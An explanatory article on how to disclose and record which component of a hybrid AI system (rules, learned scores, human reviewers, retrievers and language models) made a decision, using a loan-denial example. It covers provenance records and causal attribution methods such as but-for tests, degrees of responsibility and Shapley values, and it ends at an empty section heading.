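# Disclosing Which Part of a Hybrid AI System Made a Decision

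## What a hybrid system is, and four meanings of "which part decided"

A hybrid AI system makes decisions by combining different kinds of components: fixed rules, models trained on data, stores of documents, filters that block unsafe requests, and people who review the result. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and the makers of chat assistants use them to answer questions. Each component takes an input and produces an output, and an engineer can change it or switch it off without altering the others.

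The person who receives the output usually sees a single answer under a single name. Disclosure means telling that person, or someone who oversees the system, which component produced the answer. Doing that truthfully requires first settling what "Which part decided?" means, because the question has at least four readings, and each can have a different answer even in one ordinary case.

The vocabulary comes from two lines of research. Van Bekkum and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, created a visual notation for systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning. The notation can also represent people. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, observed that the best AI results increasingly came from systems with several components. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*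 (2025) surveys designs that add retrievers, agents, tools and coordinating software to language models.

Operators have reason to build this way because it can save time and money. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, tested composed systems on object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning. These systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a single large model, while cutting response time by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%.

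### Components and their wiring

Gravara and colleagues sort the software parts into models, which predict, classify or generate; algorithms, which apply deterministic logic such as dispatching a request or enforcing a limit; and tools, such as databases and code interpreters. A hybrid system may also include people. The algorithms are easy to overlook when someone asks which part made a decision. For example, the threshold that turns a score into a refusal may be a single line of code containing a number that a person chose.

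In a sequence, each component works on the previous one's output, so later components receive an early mistake as ordinary input. A component with a veto can block an output regardless of what the others produced. Guardrails work this way, filtering a model's inputs or outputs to enforce safety or compliance limits independently of the model. A verifier is milder because it sends a poor answer back for another attempt.

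It is harder to say which part decided when a system blends scores. Suppose a lender averages two scores and refuses anyone below 640. An applicant with 600 on one and 660 on the other averages 630, and 20 more points on either would have brought approval, so it makes little sense to attribute the refusal to one score. Some card issuers keep the two scores separate instead. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), guidance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes a grid with one score on each axis and a cutoff for each. The lender accepts applicants who pass both cutoffs and rejects those who fail both, and applicants who pass only one fall in a gray area.

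A retriever searches a document store and adds what it finds to a language model's input. The model's answer may come from those documents or from its parametric memory (information stored in its weights during training), and a reader cannot tell which from the wording alone.

A router examines a request before any model answers and picks the model to handle it, for example a cheap one for an easy question. A cascade always starts with the cheap model and calls a stronger one only if the first answer scores too low. Operators can also keep a fallback model, which answers when a filter blocks the requested model or that model is unavailable. All these arrangements can look the same to the user.

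People can take part in a hybrid system's decisions at different points. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, uses the term "human oversight" for systems in which a person sees every prediction and accepts or rejects it. In other systems, a gating function sends each case to either the machine or a person, typically based on how uncertain the machine's prediction is. The survey also covers newer designs in which the person and the machine correct each other over repeated rounds.

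In finance, it is already common for people to review only the exceptions. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 55% of AI uses in UK financial firms involved some automated decision-making. In 24% of those, models made a range of decisions alone and people oversaw only the critical or ambiguous ones. Decision-making was fully autonomous in 2% of all uses.

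### A loan application

Consider a lender that handles applications in five steps.

1. A fixed rule checks the applicant's credit file and fires if it finds a bankruptcy.
2. A learned model turns the application into a score. The lender has set the cutoff at 640.
3. If the rule fires or the score falls below 640, the software proposes denial. Otherwise it approves the loan.
4. A human reviewer looks at every proposed denial and either confirms or overturns it.
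5. After a denial, a retriever fetches passages from the lender's policy and a language model drafts the letter from them.

Apart from the letter, this design is old. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, describes automated underwriting that combines a cutoff score with separate rules, including rules about bankruptcy, and refers some applicants for manual review. When a reviewer approves an applicant whose score is below the cutoff, bankers call it a low-side override.

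One applicant scores 655, which passes, but the credit file lists a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else with the same name. The rule fires, the software proposes denial, the reviewer confirms it, and the language model drafts a letter citing the lender's bankruptcy policy.

### Four questions about one denial

| Question | Answer in this case | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts ran? | Rule, score, reviewer, retriever, language model | A record of the steps |
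| Which part emitted the final output? | The reviewer emitted the decision, the language model the letter | The last steps in that record |
| Which part made the difference? | The rule and the reviewer, either of which could have prevented the denial | Running the case again with one part changed |
| Who must answer for it? | The lender, and whoever had the duty to match the file to the applicant | Law, contracts and the division of duties |

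A list of the parts that ran requires only a trace, the recorded sequence of steps behind the output. The list rules out little, because it includes the score even though the score favoured the applicant. But it can expose a false general claim. A lender that tells all its customers that a person reviews each decision misleads some of them, because an applicant with a clean file and a score of 700 gets a loan without any reviewer. Binns and Veale raise this problem for European data protection law in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), noting that a process with adequate human involvement overall may be fully automated for some of the people in it.

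Emission is what the applicant sees, but it is a poor guide to what caused the decision. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) studies a chain of three language models in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works from the proposal, and a critic reviews or revises the result. The pipeline publishes the critic's answer whenever there is one, so the critic can emit mistakes that began with the planner. The paper therefore traces an error to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired.

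Under the but-for test, a component made the difference if changing its behaviour would have prevented the denial. If the rule had not fired, the software would have approved the loan. The applicant would also have got the loan if the reviewer had overturned the proposal. No change to the score would have helped, and a different language model would only have changed the letter. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough for a denial. If the score had also been 600, removing only the rule or only the score would have left the denial in place, although the two together plainly produced it.

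The test also shows that it is imprecise to say "the model" refused a loan. Suppose the file is clean and the score is 631. The learned model produced the score, but the refusal also depended on the cutoff, which the FDIC treats as management's choice about how to balance approvals against losses. A lender with a cutoff of 620 would have approved the same applicant on the same score.

Rerunning the software cannot settle who must answer for a decision, because that depends on people's duties. In the bankruptcy case, the rule worked exactly as written, but the record it was applied to was false. *SETA* (2026), which presents a method for finding faults in systems of several models, warns of this pattern, in which the first component to fail visibly may be carrying a subtle error from further upstream that no check was written to catch.

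*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds a test of responsibility, developed for AI agents that write software. The test distinguishes a component that only passed on a bad input from one that had both the information and the responsibility to reject it. A checker is not responsible for an error just because it could have caught it. By this test, the reviewer is responsible for the false bankruptcy only if the lender had made identity checks part of the job and supplied the data to do them. Otherwise, the responsibility belongs to whoever matched the record to the applicant, possibly at the credit bureau. The lender still has to answer to the applicant for its own decision.

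*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, treats accountability as a relation between someone who must explain and someone entitled to judge the explanation. It lists the people and organisations who can give an explanation and the evidence each would provide. Application developers have logs and records of what the system retrieved, deploying organisations have policies and role assignments, and professionals have review records and sign-offs. A rule can change whether a loan is approved, but it cannot be accountable in this sense because it cannot justify itself to anyone or correct a mistake.

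A German dispute shows that these questions can have different answers. SCHUFA, a credit agency, computes scores automatically, and banks then grant or refuse credit. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency's scoring can therefore count as a decision too, even though the bank issues the refusal. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the referring German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That is evidence about applications in general, but it doesn't show whether the score changed the outcome of any particular one.

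### Input features are a separate question

Much of the research on explaining AI decisions concerns a single model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features (how much each input changed the output), to training data, and to components, which are neurons, attention heads or layers inside one network. In a hybrid system, a component is a whole rule, model or reviewer.

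A feature attribution for the score of 655 might correctly show that high card balances lowered the score by 30 points. But that would not explain the denial, because the score passed. The applicant could spend a year paying down those balances while someone else's bankruptcy stayed on the file.

The name of a feature also doesn't identify the component that used it, because payment history can feed both a learned score and a reviewer's judgement. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary on US credit rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers this overlap. If an application passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses it, the lender must draw its reasons from what the person reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. The lender therefore has to identify the deciding component first, and asking which inputs lowered the score helps only if the score was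 a deciding component.

Many feature attribution methods remove an input and measure how the output changes, much as an engineer might switch off a component and run the case again. Zhang and colleagues note that simple versions of this method miss interactions between features. The same difficulty arises between components in the loan example, where the rule and the score overlap.

### Who needs the answer

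The applicant needs to know what to contest or change. If the bankruptcy on record is false, the applicant can dispute it. If the score was too low, paying down debt or trying a lender with a lower cutoff makes more sense. If a reviewer had doubts, new documents may resolve them. This is why the CFPB requires a lender that refuses credit because of an automatic-denial factor to disclose that specific factor. In the bankruptcy case, "credit history" would be a true reason but would tell the applicant almost nothing about what to do next.

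Operators need to know which part decided so they can repair the right one. Rewriting the language model's instructions would improve the letter but wouldn't prevent the next mistaken denial. Operators also need to know how often each part decides. The FDIC's measures of underwriting include the low-side override rate, which is the share of applicants below the cutoff who received credit anyway. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cutoff score at all.

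Auditors and regulators need to know which part decided, partly because different components fall under different controls. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding and meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, covers a learned credit score. It excludes generative AI and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, though banks should still decide on suitable controls for both. The denial in the example depended on a bankruptcy rule and a reviewer, so an examiner who checked only the lender's models would find no problem with the score and miss the fault.

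## What a system must record while it decides

The software must record evidence as it decides, or nobody can later work out which component refused a loan. A log of only the steps and their times isn't enough, because a week later the same step may run with a different model, a different cutoff or a corrected credit file. A provenance record links each item of data to the step that produced it, and each step to the component or person responsible for it.

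### Recording one loan application

The applicant who scored 655 was denied, and their credit file listed someone else's bankruptcy. To reconstruct that denial, the lender would need to save the following at each step.

| Step | What to save | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy rule | The rule's version, the credit file as it stood, the entry that matched | Was the rule wrong, or the file? |
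| Score | The model's version, its inputs, the score of 655 | Which model scored the applicant, and on what data? |
| Proposed denial | Both results, the cutoff of 640, the logic that combined them | Did the rule or the score point to denial? |
| Human review | The reviewer's identity, the material on screen, the action and its time | Could the reviewer have spotted the false match? |
| Letter | The policy passages retrieved, the language model's version and full instructions, the final text | Did the stated reasons come from the lender's policy? |

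Every output also needs an identifier, which the next step records as its input. Timestamps can't replace that link. If the credit bureau corrected the file at 11:59 and the reviewer confirmed the denial at noon, someone with only the times would probably infer that the reviewer saw the corrected file, but the screen may still have shown the old one.

Rules are the easiest components to record. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) describes a system for insurance claims in which a language model translates the policy's terms into formal logic and experts can correct the translation. A theorem prover, which is software that checks whether a conclusion follows from given statements, then decides each claim and returns a minimal set of the rules and facts its proof needed.

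A learned model has nothing so compact to record, so the system must record the model's version and inputs instead. Even the version is easy to lose if the software loads whatever model file is on the disk. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a plant-imaging system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US that keeps its models in a catalogue of versions. For a finished analysis, the system can print a "provenance card" listing the model's identifier and training date, the version of the code, and the machine that ran each task.

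### The same loan in PROV

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets out a general format for such records in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a score. An activity occurs over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. When a thing changes, PROV-DM can treat the new version as a new entity, so a corrected credit file need not overwrite the one that the rule read.

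W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) demonstrates the text notation on a newspaper chart that a blogger suspects is wrong. In the same notation, the core of the loan record looks like this:

```
entity(loan:file1, [loan:bankruptcy="listed"])
entity(loan:ruleResult, [loan:outcome="fired"])
entity(loan:score, [loan:value=655])
entity(loan:proposal, [loan:outcome="deny"])
entity(loan:decision, [loan:outcome="denial confirmed"])

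activity(loan:checkRule)
used(loan:checkRule, loan:file1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(loan:ruleResult, loan:checkRule, -)
wasAssociatedWith(loan:checkRule, loan:ruleEngine, loan:bankruptcyRule_v3)

activity(loan:computeScore)
used(loan:computeScore, loan:application, -)
wasGeneratedBy(loan:score, loan:computeScore, -)
wasAssociatedWith(loan:computeScore, loan:scoreModel_v7, -)

activity(loan:propose)
used(loan:propose, loan:ruleResult, -)
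used(loan:propose, loan:score, -)
wasGeneratedBy(loan:proposal, loan:propose, -)
wasAssociatedWith(loan:propose, loan:software, loan:cutoff640)

activity(loan:review)
used(loan:review, loan:proposal, -)
wasGeneratedBy(loan:decision, loan:review, -)
wasAssociatedWith(loan:review, loan:reviewer12, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(loan:reviewer12, loan:lender)

activity(loan:retrieve)
used(loan:retrieve, loan:decision, -)
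used(loan:retrieve, loan:policy_2026, -)
wasGeneratedBy(loan:passages, loan:retrieve, -)
wasAssociatedWith(loan:retrieve, loan:retriever, -)

activity(loan:draft)
used(loan:draft, loan:decision, -)
used(loan:draft, loan:passages, -)
wasGeneratedBy(loan:letter, loan:draft, -)
wasAssociatedWith(loan:draft, loan:languageModel_v2, loan:prompt_v5)
```

A dash marks an optional detail, such as a time, that the example leaves out. The last item in a `wasAssociatedWith` line is the plan, PROV's term for the procedure the agent followed. Here the plans include the rule, the cutoff and the language model's instructions. The `actedOnBehalfOf` line records that the reviewer acted for the lender. The review step has no `used` line for the credit file, so according to this record the reviewer worked from the proposal alone and had no chance to notice the false match.

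The links lead back from the letter, through the review and the proposal, to the credit file. But, like a plain list of steps, they include the score, which favoured the applicant. W3C warns against assuming that everything an activity used influenced the result. If a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, the painting doesn't derive from that paint, even though the same activity used the paint and produced the painting. PROV has a separate relation, `wasDerivedFrom`, for real influence, but whoever writes the record must determine when it holds. PROV's "attribution" relation assigns responsibility for an entity to an agent, but doesn't identify which component made the difference.

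A component can affect a decision without appearing on the trail. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined a film recommender in which one search method never returned *Mary Poppins* but helped keep it off a user's list by adding support to competing films. Detecting such an effect requires replay (running the case again with a component changed), so the provenance record must preserve whatever is needed for replay.

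### Following a decision across organisations

The lender's record begins when the credit file arrives, but the mistake may have happened earlier, at the bureau. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) observed that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary. They proposed recording the whole chain of inputs that leads to a decision, along with the decision's later effects. With such a record, the applicant could find out who matched the bankruptcy to the wrong person, and the bureau could find out which other lenders had received the false entry.

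Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways to capture the data. In "disclosed" provenance, developers write the recording into each application, so the record contains only what they thought to include. In "observed" provenance, the operating system or platform records data as it moves between applications. This captures interactions nobody planned for, but it produces very large records. Singh and colleagues expect most systems to need both, since no platform can observe what an employee was thinking.

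Observation can also miss events. *ExecWeave* (2026) tested a collector that checks at intervals which processes and network connections are active on a computer. The collector could miss any that were too brief, and a missed process can lead to a false attribution. If two processes could have produced a file and the collector recorded only one, that one looks like the certain cause. *ExecWeave* therefore doesn't treat a single visible candidate as proof when evidence may be missing.

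Sharing records between companies also creates a conflict of interest, because a complete record may be evidence against the company that kept it. Singh and colleagues note that it can equally clear the company of blame, which gives careful operators some reason to share their records.

### Records of the process around the decision

The loan denial depended partly on choices people made long before the application, when they chose the cutoff, selected the training data, and decided that reviewers wouldn't check identities. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that records should cover these choices too. They took the idea from English administrative law, in which courts reviewing a public body's decision mostly assess how the body reached it, and rarely whether it was right.

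Their framework has twelve steps in four stages:

- **Commissioning:** problem definition, impact assessment and procurement
- **Model building:** data collection, pre-processing, training and testing
- **Decision-making:** deployment, use and consequences
- **Investigation:** audit and disclosure

A PROV record of one loan falls almost entirely under "use". It includes the number 640 but not who chose it or what they were trying to achieve.

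For the use step, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often drifts from written procedure. A manual may require reviewers to open the credit file before confirming a denial, but only a record of their actions can show whether they did. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, since people examining the records may be unable to find what they need. They recommend records that are accurate, proportionate, understandable and relevant to whoever will ask for an account.

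Cobbe and colleagues left the format of the records to later work. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes one for individual decisions, based on ten questions. Several overlap with the PROV record: who made the claim, what material the decision rested on, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. A record should also include why the matter needed a decision, what the result does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, whether anyone can derive it again, and where to challenge it. The loan record above does not include where to challenge the decision, which may be what the applicant cares about most.

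Brandes tested the questions on the format of the EU database in which online platforms report their decisions to restrict content, which others had designed. Of the ten questions, four could be answered fully from the format, two partly and four not at all. In 18 of 25 real entries, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it, but the result suggests that even a legally required record can name a rule without showing how the rule was applied.

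### Tracing AI agents

The loan system always runs its steps in a known order, but an AI agent may follow a different sequence each time. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses the next steps and calls other software as tools. Its operators can't draw the graph in advance, so the software has to build it during the run.

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV for this purpose. Their model adds types for AI agents, tool calls, prompts, responses and individual calls to a language model, and links them to a workflow's ordinary steps. They demonstrated it on a workflow imitating a metal 3D printer under development at Oak Ridge. For each printed layer, a physics model generates options, another step scores them, and an agent asks a language model to choose. Each choice feeds into the next layer, so one bad answer can spoil every later layer. An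 engineer can follow the graph back from a strange choice to the exact prompt and sensor data behind it, or forward to every layer it affected.

That demonstration didn't measure the overhead of recording. The later plant-imaging system uses the same recording software, and Rosendo and colleagues report that the software added less than 1% to running time over a 40-day campaign while capturing every agent decision, model exchange and computing job. All language-model calls passed through a single gateway, so coverage didn't depend on programmers remembering to add recording code.

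Other measurements are much less favourable. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), a gateway and recorder for agent actions added 65.9% to the time of a minimal task, but only 4.4% to a batch of tasks running in parallel. *ExecWeave* added substantial time to all three of its test workloads. Much of the difference is probably due to the work being recorded. The Oak Ridge system took about five minutes to analyse new images for eight plants, so a short recording delay adds little to the total, but the same delay could double the time of a simple rule check.

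A record takes little storage if it contains only events. In *Proof of Execution*, a compressed trace of eight events took about 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 such runs a day would produce about 330 megabytes a month. Saving the text that a language model read can multiply that by ten or a hundred.

Commercial tools are converging on OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common names for the data software produces about how it runs. It describes a run as a set of "spans", each covering one operation, such as a model call. Its conventions for AI have grown to cover more of a hybrid system. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists a span for document retrieval among the additions in version 1.40.

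The conventions are still unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports no official release from there by 21 August. Existing tools also keep emitting the older names by default, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so an auditor who searches only for the new name could miss records that use the old one. The recommended title of a model-call span contains the model that the software requested, which may differ from the one that responded if a router or fallback redirected the call.

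The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been developing a general standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain from source to outcome. They also distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it, since the two are easy to confuse in a trace. In the loan example, the false bankruptcy entry caused the denial, although it was no evidence about this applicant. The policy passage supports the wording of the letter but had no influence on the decision.

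### The recorder in automated cars

UN Regulation 157 already requires cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed without the driver's input, to record whether the system or the driver was in control. Each car must carry a "data storage system for automated driving", which stores a timestamped entry when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating.

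Records of takeover requests matter because the system keeps driving for a time after making one. Without them, an investigator might blame the driver for something that happened while the car was still steering itself.

The recorder can be this simple because control passes only between the driver and the system, at moments the car can detect. A loan decision has no such handover, since the rule and the reviewer both contributed to the same denial. Even in a car, knowing who was in control doesn't establish what caused a crash. If a driver grabs the wheel one second before a crash, the record will correctly show a human in control, but the investigator will still need other data to judge whether the system had already made the crash unavoidable.

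### Where records fall short

A system cannot record the output of a component that never ran. Suppose the lender's software stops as soon as the bankruptcy rule refuses an applicant, to save time and computing costs. The record then contains no score, so nobody can tell whether the applicant would have been refused without the rule. The lender could compute the score anyway, or save the application and the model so that someone can compute it later. The minimal proofs in Peer and Stabinger's system can leave a similar gap. If two rules each exclude a claim, a proof needs only one of them, so a customer who successfully disputes that rule may then have the claim excluded under the other.

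Unlogged changes are harder to notice. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update a model's weights, safety layers and system prompt (its standing instructions) after release, while the companies using it change their own prompts and document stores. A lender can number the versions of its own prompt, but it can't number the provider's changes unless the provider announces them. As a result, two records naming the same model may describe systems that behave differently.

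Some outputs can't be reliably reproduced even from a complete record, because language models usually pick each word partly by chance. Peer and Stabinger note that the models' outputs can vary even in setups meant to be deterministic. The lender therefore has to save the letter itself, since running the model again may produce a different one. The reviewer's judgement isn't repeatable either. Brandes accepts this and asks only that the record identify the parts no one can repeat, so that readers don't mistake a judgement for a calculation.

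A more complete record carries a greater privacy risk. To be useful, the loan record must contain the applicant's finances and the reviewer's identity. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records can expose vulnerable people if they leak, or attract the interest of police and surveillance agencies. Deleting the records early reduces that risk but may destroy the evidence before the applicant complains. Logging duties, such as those in the EU AI Act, give lenders a reason to keep more. A lender could keep only a digital fingerprint of the credit file. It could later use the fingerprint to check whether a given copy is the one the rule used, but couldn't recreate the file if every copy were gone.

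A record can be complete but false. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including some that cited evidence missing from the record. Stricter checks can catch such contradictions, but no check limited to the record can distinguish a true account from a false one in the same form. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting the content of records or falsifying them. Tamper-evident logs can reveal changes made after an entry was written, but not whether the entry was false from the start.

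## Computing which component made the difference

A lender with a good enough record can use replay to find out which component made the difference. Replay works only if the lender reruns every step after the change. If an engineer switches off the bankruptcy rule but reuses the recorded proposal to deny, the reviewer's confirmation still follows and the rule seems to have had no effect. If the software recomputes the proposal, the applicant who scored 655 gets the loan.

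That applicant's case is easy because only the rule pointed to denial. Suppose another applicant has the same false bankruptcy on file and a score of 600, and the reviewer again confirms the denial. The lender's logic is:

```
denied = (rule fires OR score is below 640) AND reviewer confirms
```

Now all three components point to denial. The rule and the score both fail the but-for test, since either was enough without the other. Only a different decision by the reviewer would have produced a loan, so the test identifies only the reviewer. A lender that relied on this test alone would retrain its reviewers and leave the false bankruptcy on file.

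Halpern (2015) writes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that the but-for test is the standard test in law and is well known to fail in such cases.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get around this by allowing other changes first. A contingency is a set of changes to other components that leaves the outcome as it was but makes the component under examination decisive. If the smallest contingency contains k changes, the component's degree of responsibility is:

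```
1 / (1 + k)
```

A component that passes the but-for test is decisive without any other changes, so its degree is 1. If no set of changes would make a component decisive, its degree is 0.

In their example, a candidate wins an election 11–0, so no single voter could have changed the result. If five voters had chosen the other candidate, the count would have been 6–5, and any of the remaining six could have reversed the result. Each voter therefore has a degree of 1/6. When the actual count is 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

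In the loan case, the engineer first raises the score above 640. The rule still fires, so the denial stands. Switching off the rule as well produces an approval. The rule makes a difference only after one other change, so its degree is 1/2. The score's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason. The reviewer's degree is 1.

Richard Wright's NESS test is a similar remedy from legal theory. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the structural approach. Under NESS, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The rule and the reviewer together were sufficient for the denial, but the reviewer alone was not, so the rule counts as a cause.

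### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a result among the parties that produced it. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For the loan, all three components start out favouring approval and are switched towards denial one at a time. There are six possible orders, and in each one a single component's switch changes the outcome to denial.

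| Order in which components turn to denial | Component that completes it |
|---|---|
| Rule, score, reviewer | Reviewer |
| Rule, reviewer, score | Reviewer |
| Score, rule, reviewer | Reviewer |
| Score, reviewer, rule | Reviewer |
| Reviewer, rule, score | Rule |
| Reviewer, score, rule | Score |

The reviewer completes the denial in four of the six orders and so has a Shapley value of 2/3. The rule and the score get 1/6 each. The general formula for component i, in a system of n components, is:

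```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

The sum runs over every set S of components other than i. The value v(S) is 1 if the applicant is refused when only the members of S point to denial, and 0 otherwise. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains the first bracket as the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. When i is the rule, the second bracket is 1 only for the set containing just the reviewer, and that set's weight is 1! × 1! / 3!, or 1/6.

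No other formula meets four conditions at once. The shares must add up to the whole result, interchangeable components must get equal shares, and a component that never changes the result must get nothing. When two games are combined, each component's share must equal the sum of its shares in the separate games.

### What the numbers are good for

| Component | Passes the but-for test? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
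|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Score | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

The but-for test shows whether changing one component alone would have changed the decision. Without this information, an applicant might spend months disputing the bankruptcy and then be refused because of the score.

The degree of responsibility shows how much backup a component had. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 can make the system fail on its own. The degrees in the loan case add up to 2, so they can't serve as shares. If shares are needed, for example because a lender and its suppliers have agreed to split the cost of compensating people they wrongly refused, Shapley values can provide them.

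These numbers don't measure how carefully the reviewer worked. They come from the reviewer's place in the formula, so someone who confirms every proposal unread gets the same 1 and 2/3 as someone who studies the case for an hour. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that methods based on actual causality and Shapley values tend to put disproportionate blame on whoever contributes more to an outcome. They propose a framework that also accounts for what each party could be expected to know.

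Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately, through a "degree of blame". This is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. Suppose the reviewer of the first application (score 655) believed that 2% of bankruptcy matches were false. The reviewer's degree of blame for refusing someone over another person's bankruptcy is then 0.02, although the degree of responsibility is 1. If the reviewer's job included an identity check that would have exposed the mistake, a court might instead use what the reviewer should have known, which would bring the degree of blame close to 1.

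Operators can also change these numbers by changing the system's components. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou and Singla, 2022) argues that a fair measure must consider a party's ability to manipulate its own degree of responsibility. Suppose the lender adds a second, nearly identical score, which also refuses the applicant. The rule is unchanged, but its degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and its Shapley value from 1/6 to 1/12.

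### When one component gets there first

The way the components are connected can change which one made the difference, even when the applicant and the rules stay the same. In an example Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, though she plainly broke it.

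If lending software stops as soon as the bankruptcy rule fires, it never computes the score of 600, which would also have led to a denial. Halpern's 2015 definition handles this case by letting an analyst hold other parts of the system at what they actually did. Here, the analyst holds fixed the fact that the scoring step did not deny the application, then switches off the rule. This removes the denial, so the rule is a cause and the score is not.

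If the software runs both steps, then under the same definition the rule and the score are a cause only together. This suits disclosure because it translates directly into "both refused you, and correcting one would not have been enough". If the software stops early, "the bankruptcy rule refused you" is true but could mislead the applicant about the remedy, because without the bankruptcy the software would compute the score and refuse again.

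Unlike Halpern's definition, the older ones let an analyst set other components to values they never had, which leads to some odd results. In a 17–2 election, the two losing votes did not cause the winner's victory. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the older definitions count those two votes as causes, because if eight of the winner's supporters had defected to the third candidate, one of the two losing voters could have forced a tie by doing the same. Halpern nonetheless knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one, and judges them by their usefulness.

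### Nine routes to a list of films

Li and colleagues used their method, FunnelAudit (September 2026), to compute degrees of responsibility in larger systems. In their film recommender, nine search methods, called routes, each return up to 200 films for a user. A fusion step merges the lists, favouring films that rank high on several of them, and keeps 200. A ranking model then orders those 200 and displays the top ten.

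For one user, seven routes returned *Mary Poppins*, but the ranking model put it 15th. A route called SimpleX-I2I kept the film off the list without ever returning it. Switching off SimpleX-I2I alone left the film in 15th place, so the route did not count as a cause under the but-for test. The smallest contingency consisted of three other routes. With only those three off, the film still missed the list. When the audit also switched off SimpleX-I2I and reran the fusion and ranking steps, competing films lost support, *Mary Poppins* survived the cut to 200, and the ranking model placed it sixth. SimpleX-I2I therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/4.

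Li and colleagues repeated the audit on 258,809 user–item pairs from film ratings, beauty product reviews and an online shop's sales, using three methods of combining the routes. Depending on the data and the method, between 4.24% and 16.24% of cases had at least one responsible component. Switching off one component at a time found only 0.36–7.45% of the case–component pairs in which the component was responsible, and the rest needed a contingency.

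The gap would probably be much smaller in most lending systems, because nine overlapping routes provide a lot of backup for one another. Many of the hidden components also had only a low degree of responsibility. The average was between 0.15 and 0.27, and a degree of 0.25 means that three other components had to change before that one could make a difference. Even so, in a system with this much overlap, an operator learns very little from testing components one at a time and finding no effect.

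The method of combining the routes also affected attribution more than it affected the lists. Changing the method added or removed an item in at most 2.39% of cases. But when an item stayed off the list under both methods, 21–54% of the routes held responsible under either method were held responsible under only one. A software update that users barely notice can therefore make an attribution out of date.

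When an item appeared on the list, the route with the highest Shapley value, calculated from the same replays, was a responsible one in at least 96% of cases. For missing items with at least one responsible component, the figure fell to between 25% and 61%. A Shapley average includes changes to configurations in which the item was already on the list, and those changes can't explain why it was absent.

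A separately written replay program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes it recomputed, so simple coding errors are unlikely to explain the results. But Li and colleagues rebuilt their recommenders from a published design and public data, and every component behaved predictably and had only two settings. The percentages may differ in a live service.

### Choosing the alternative

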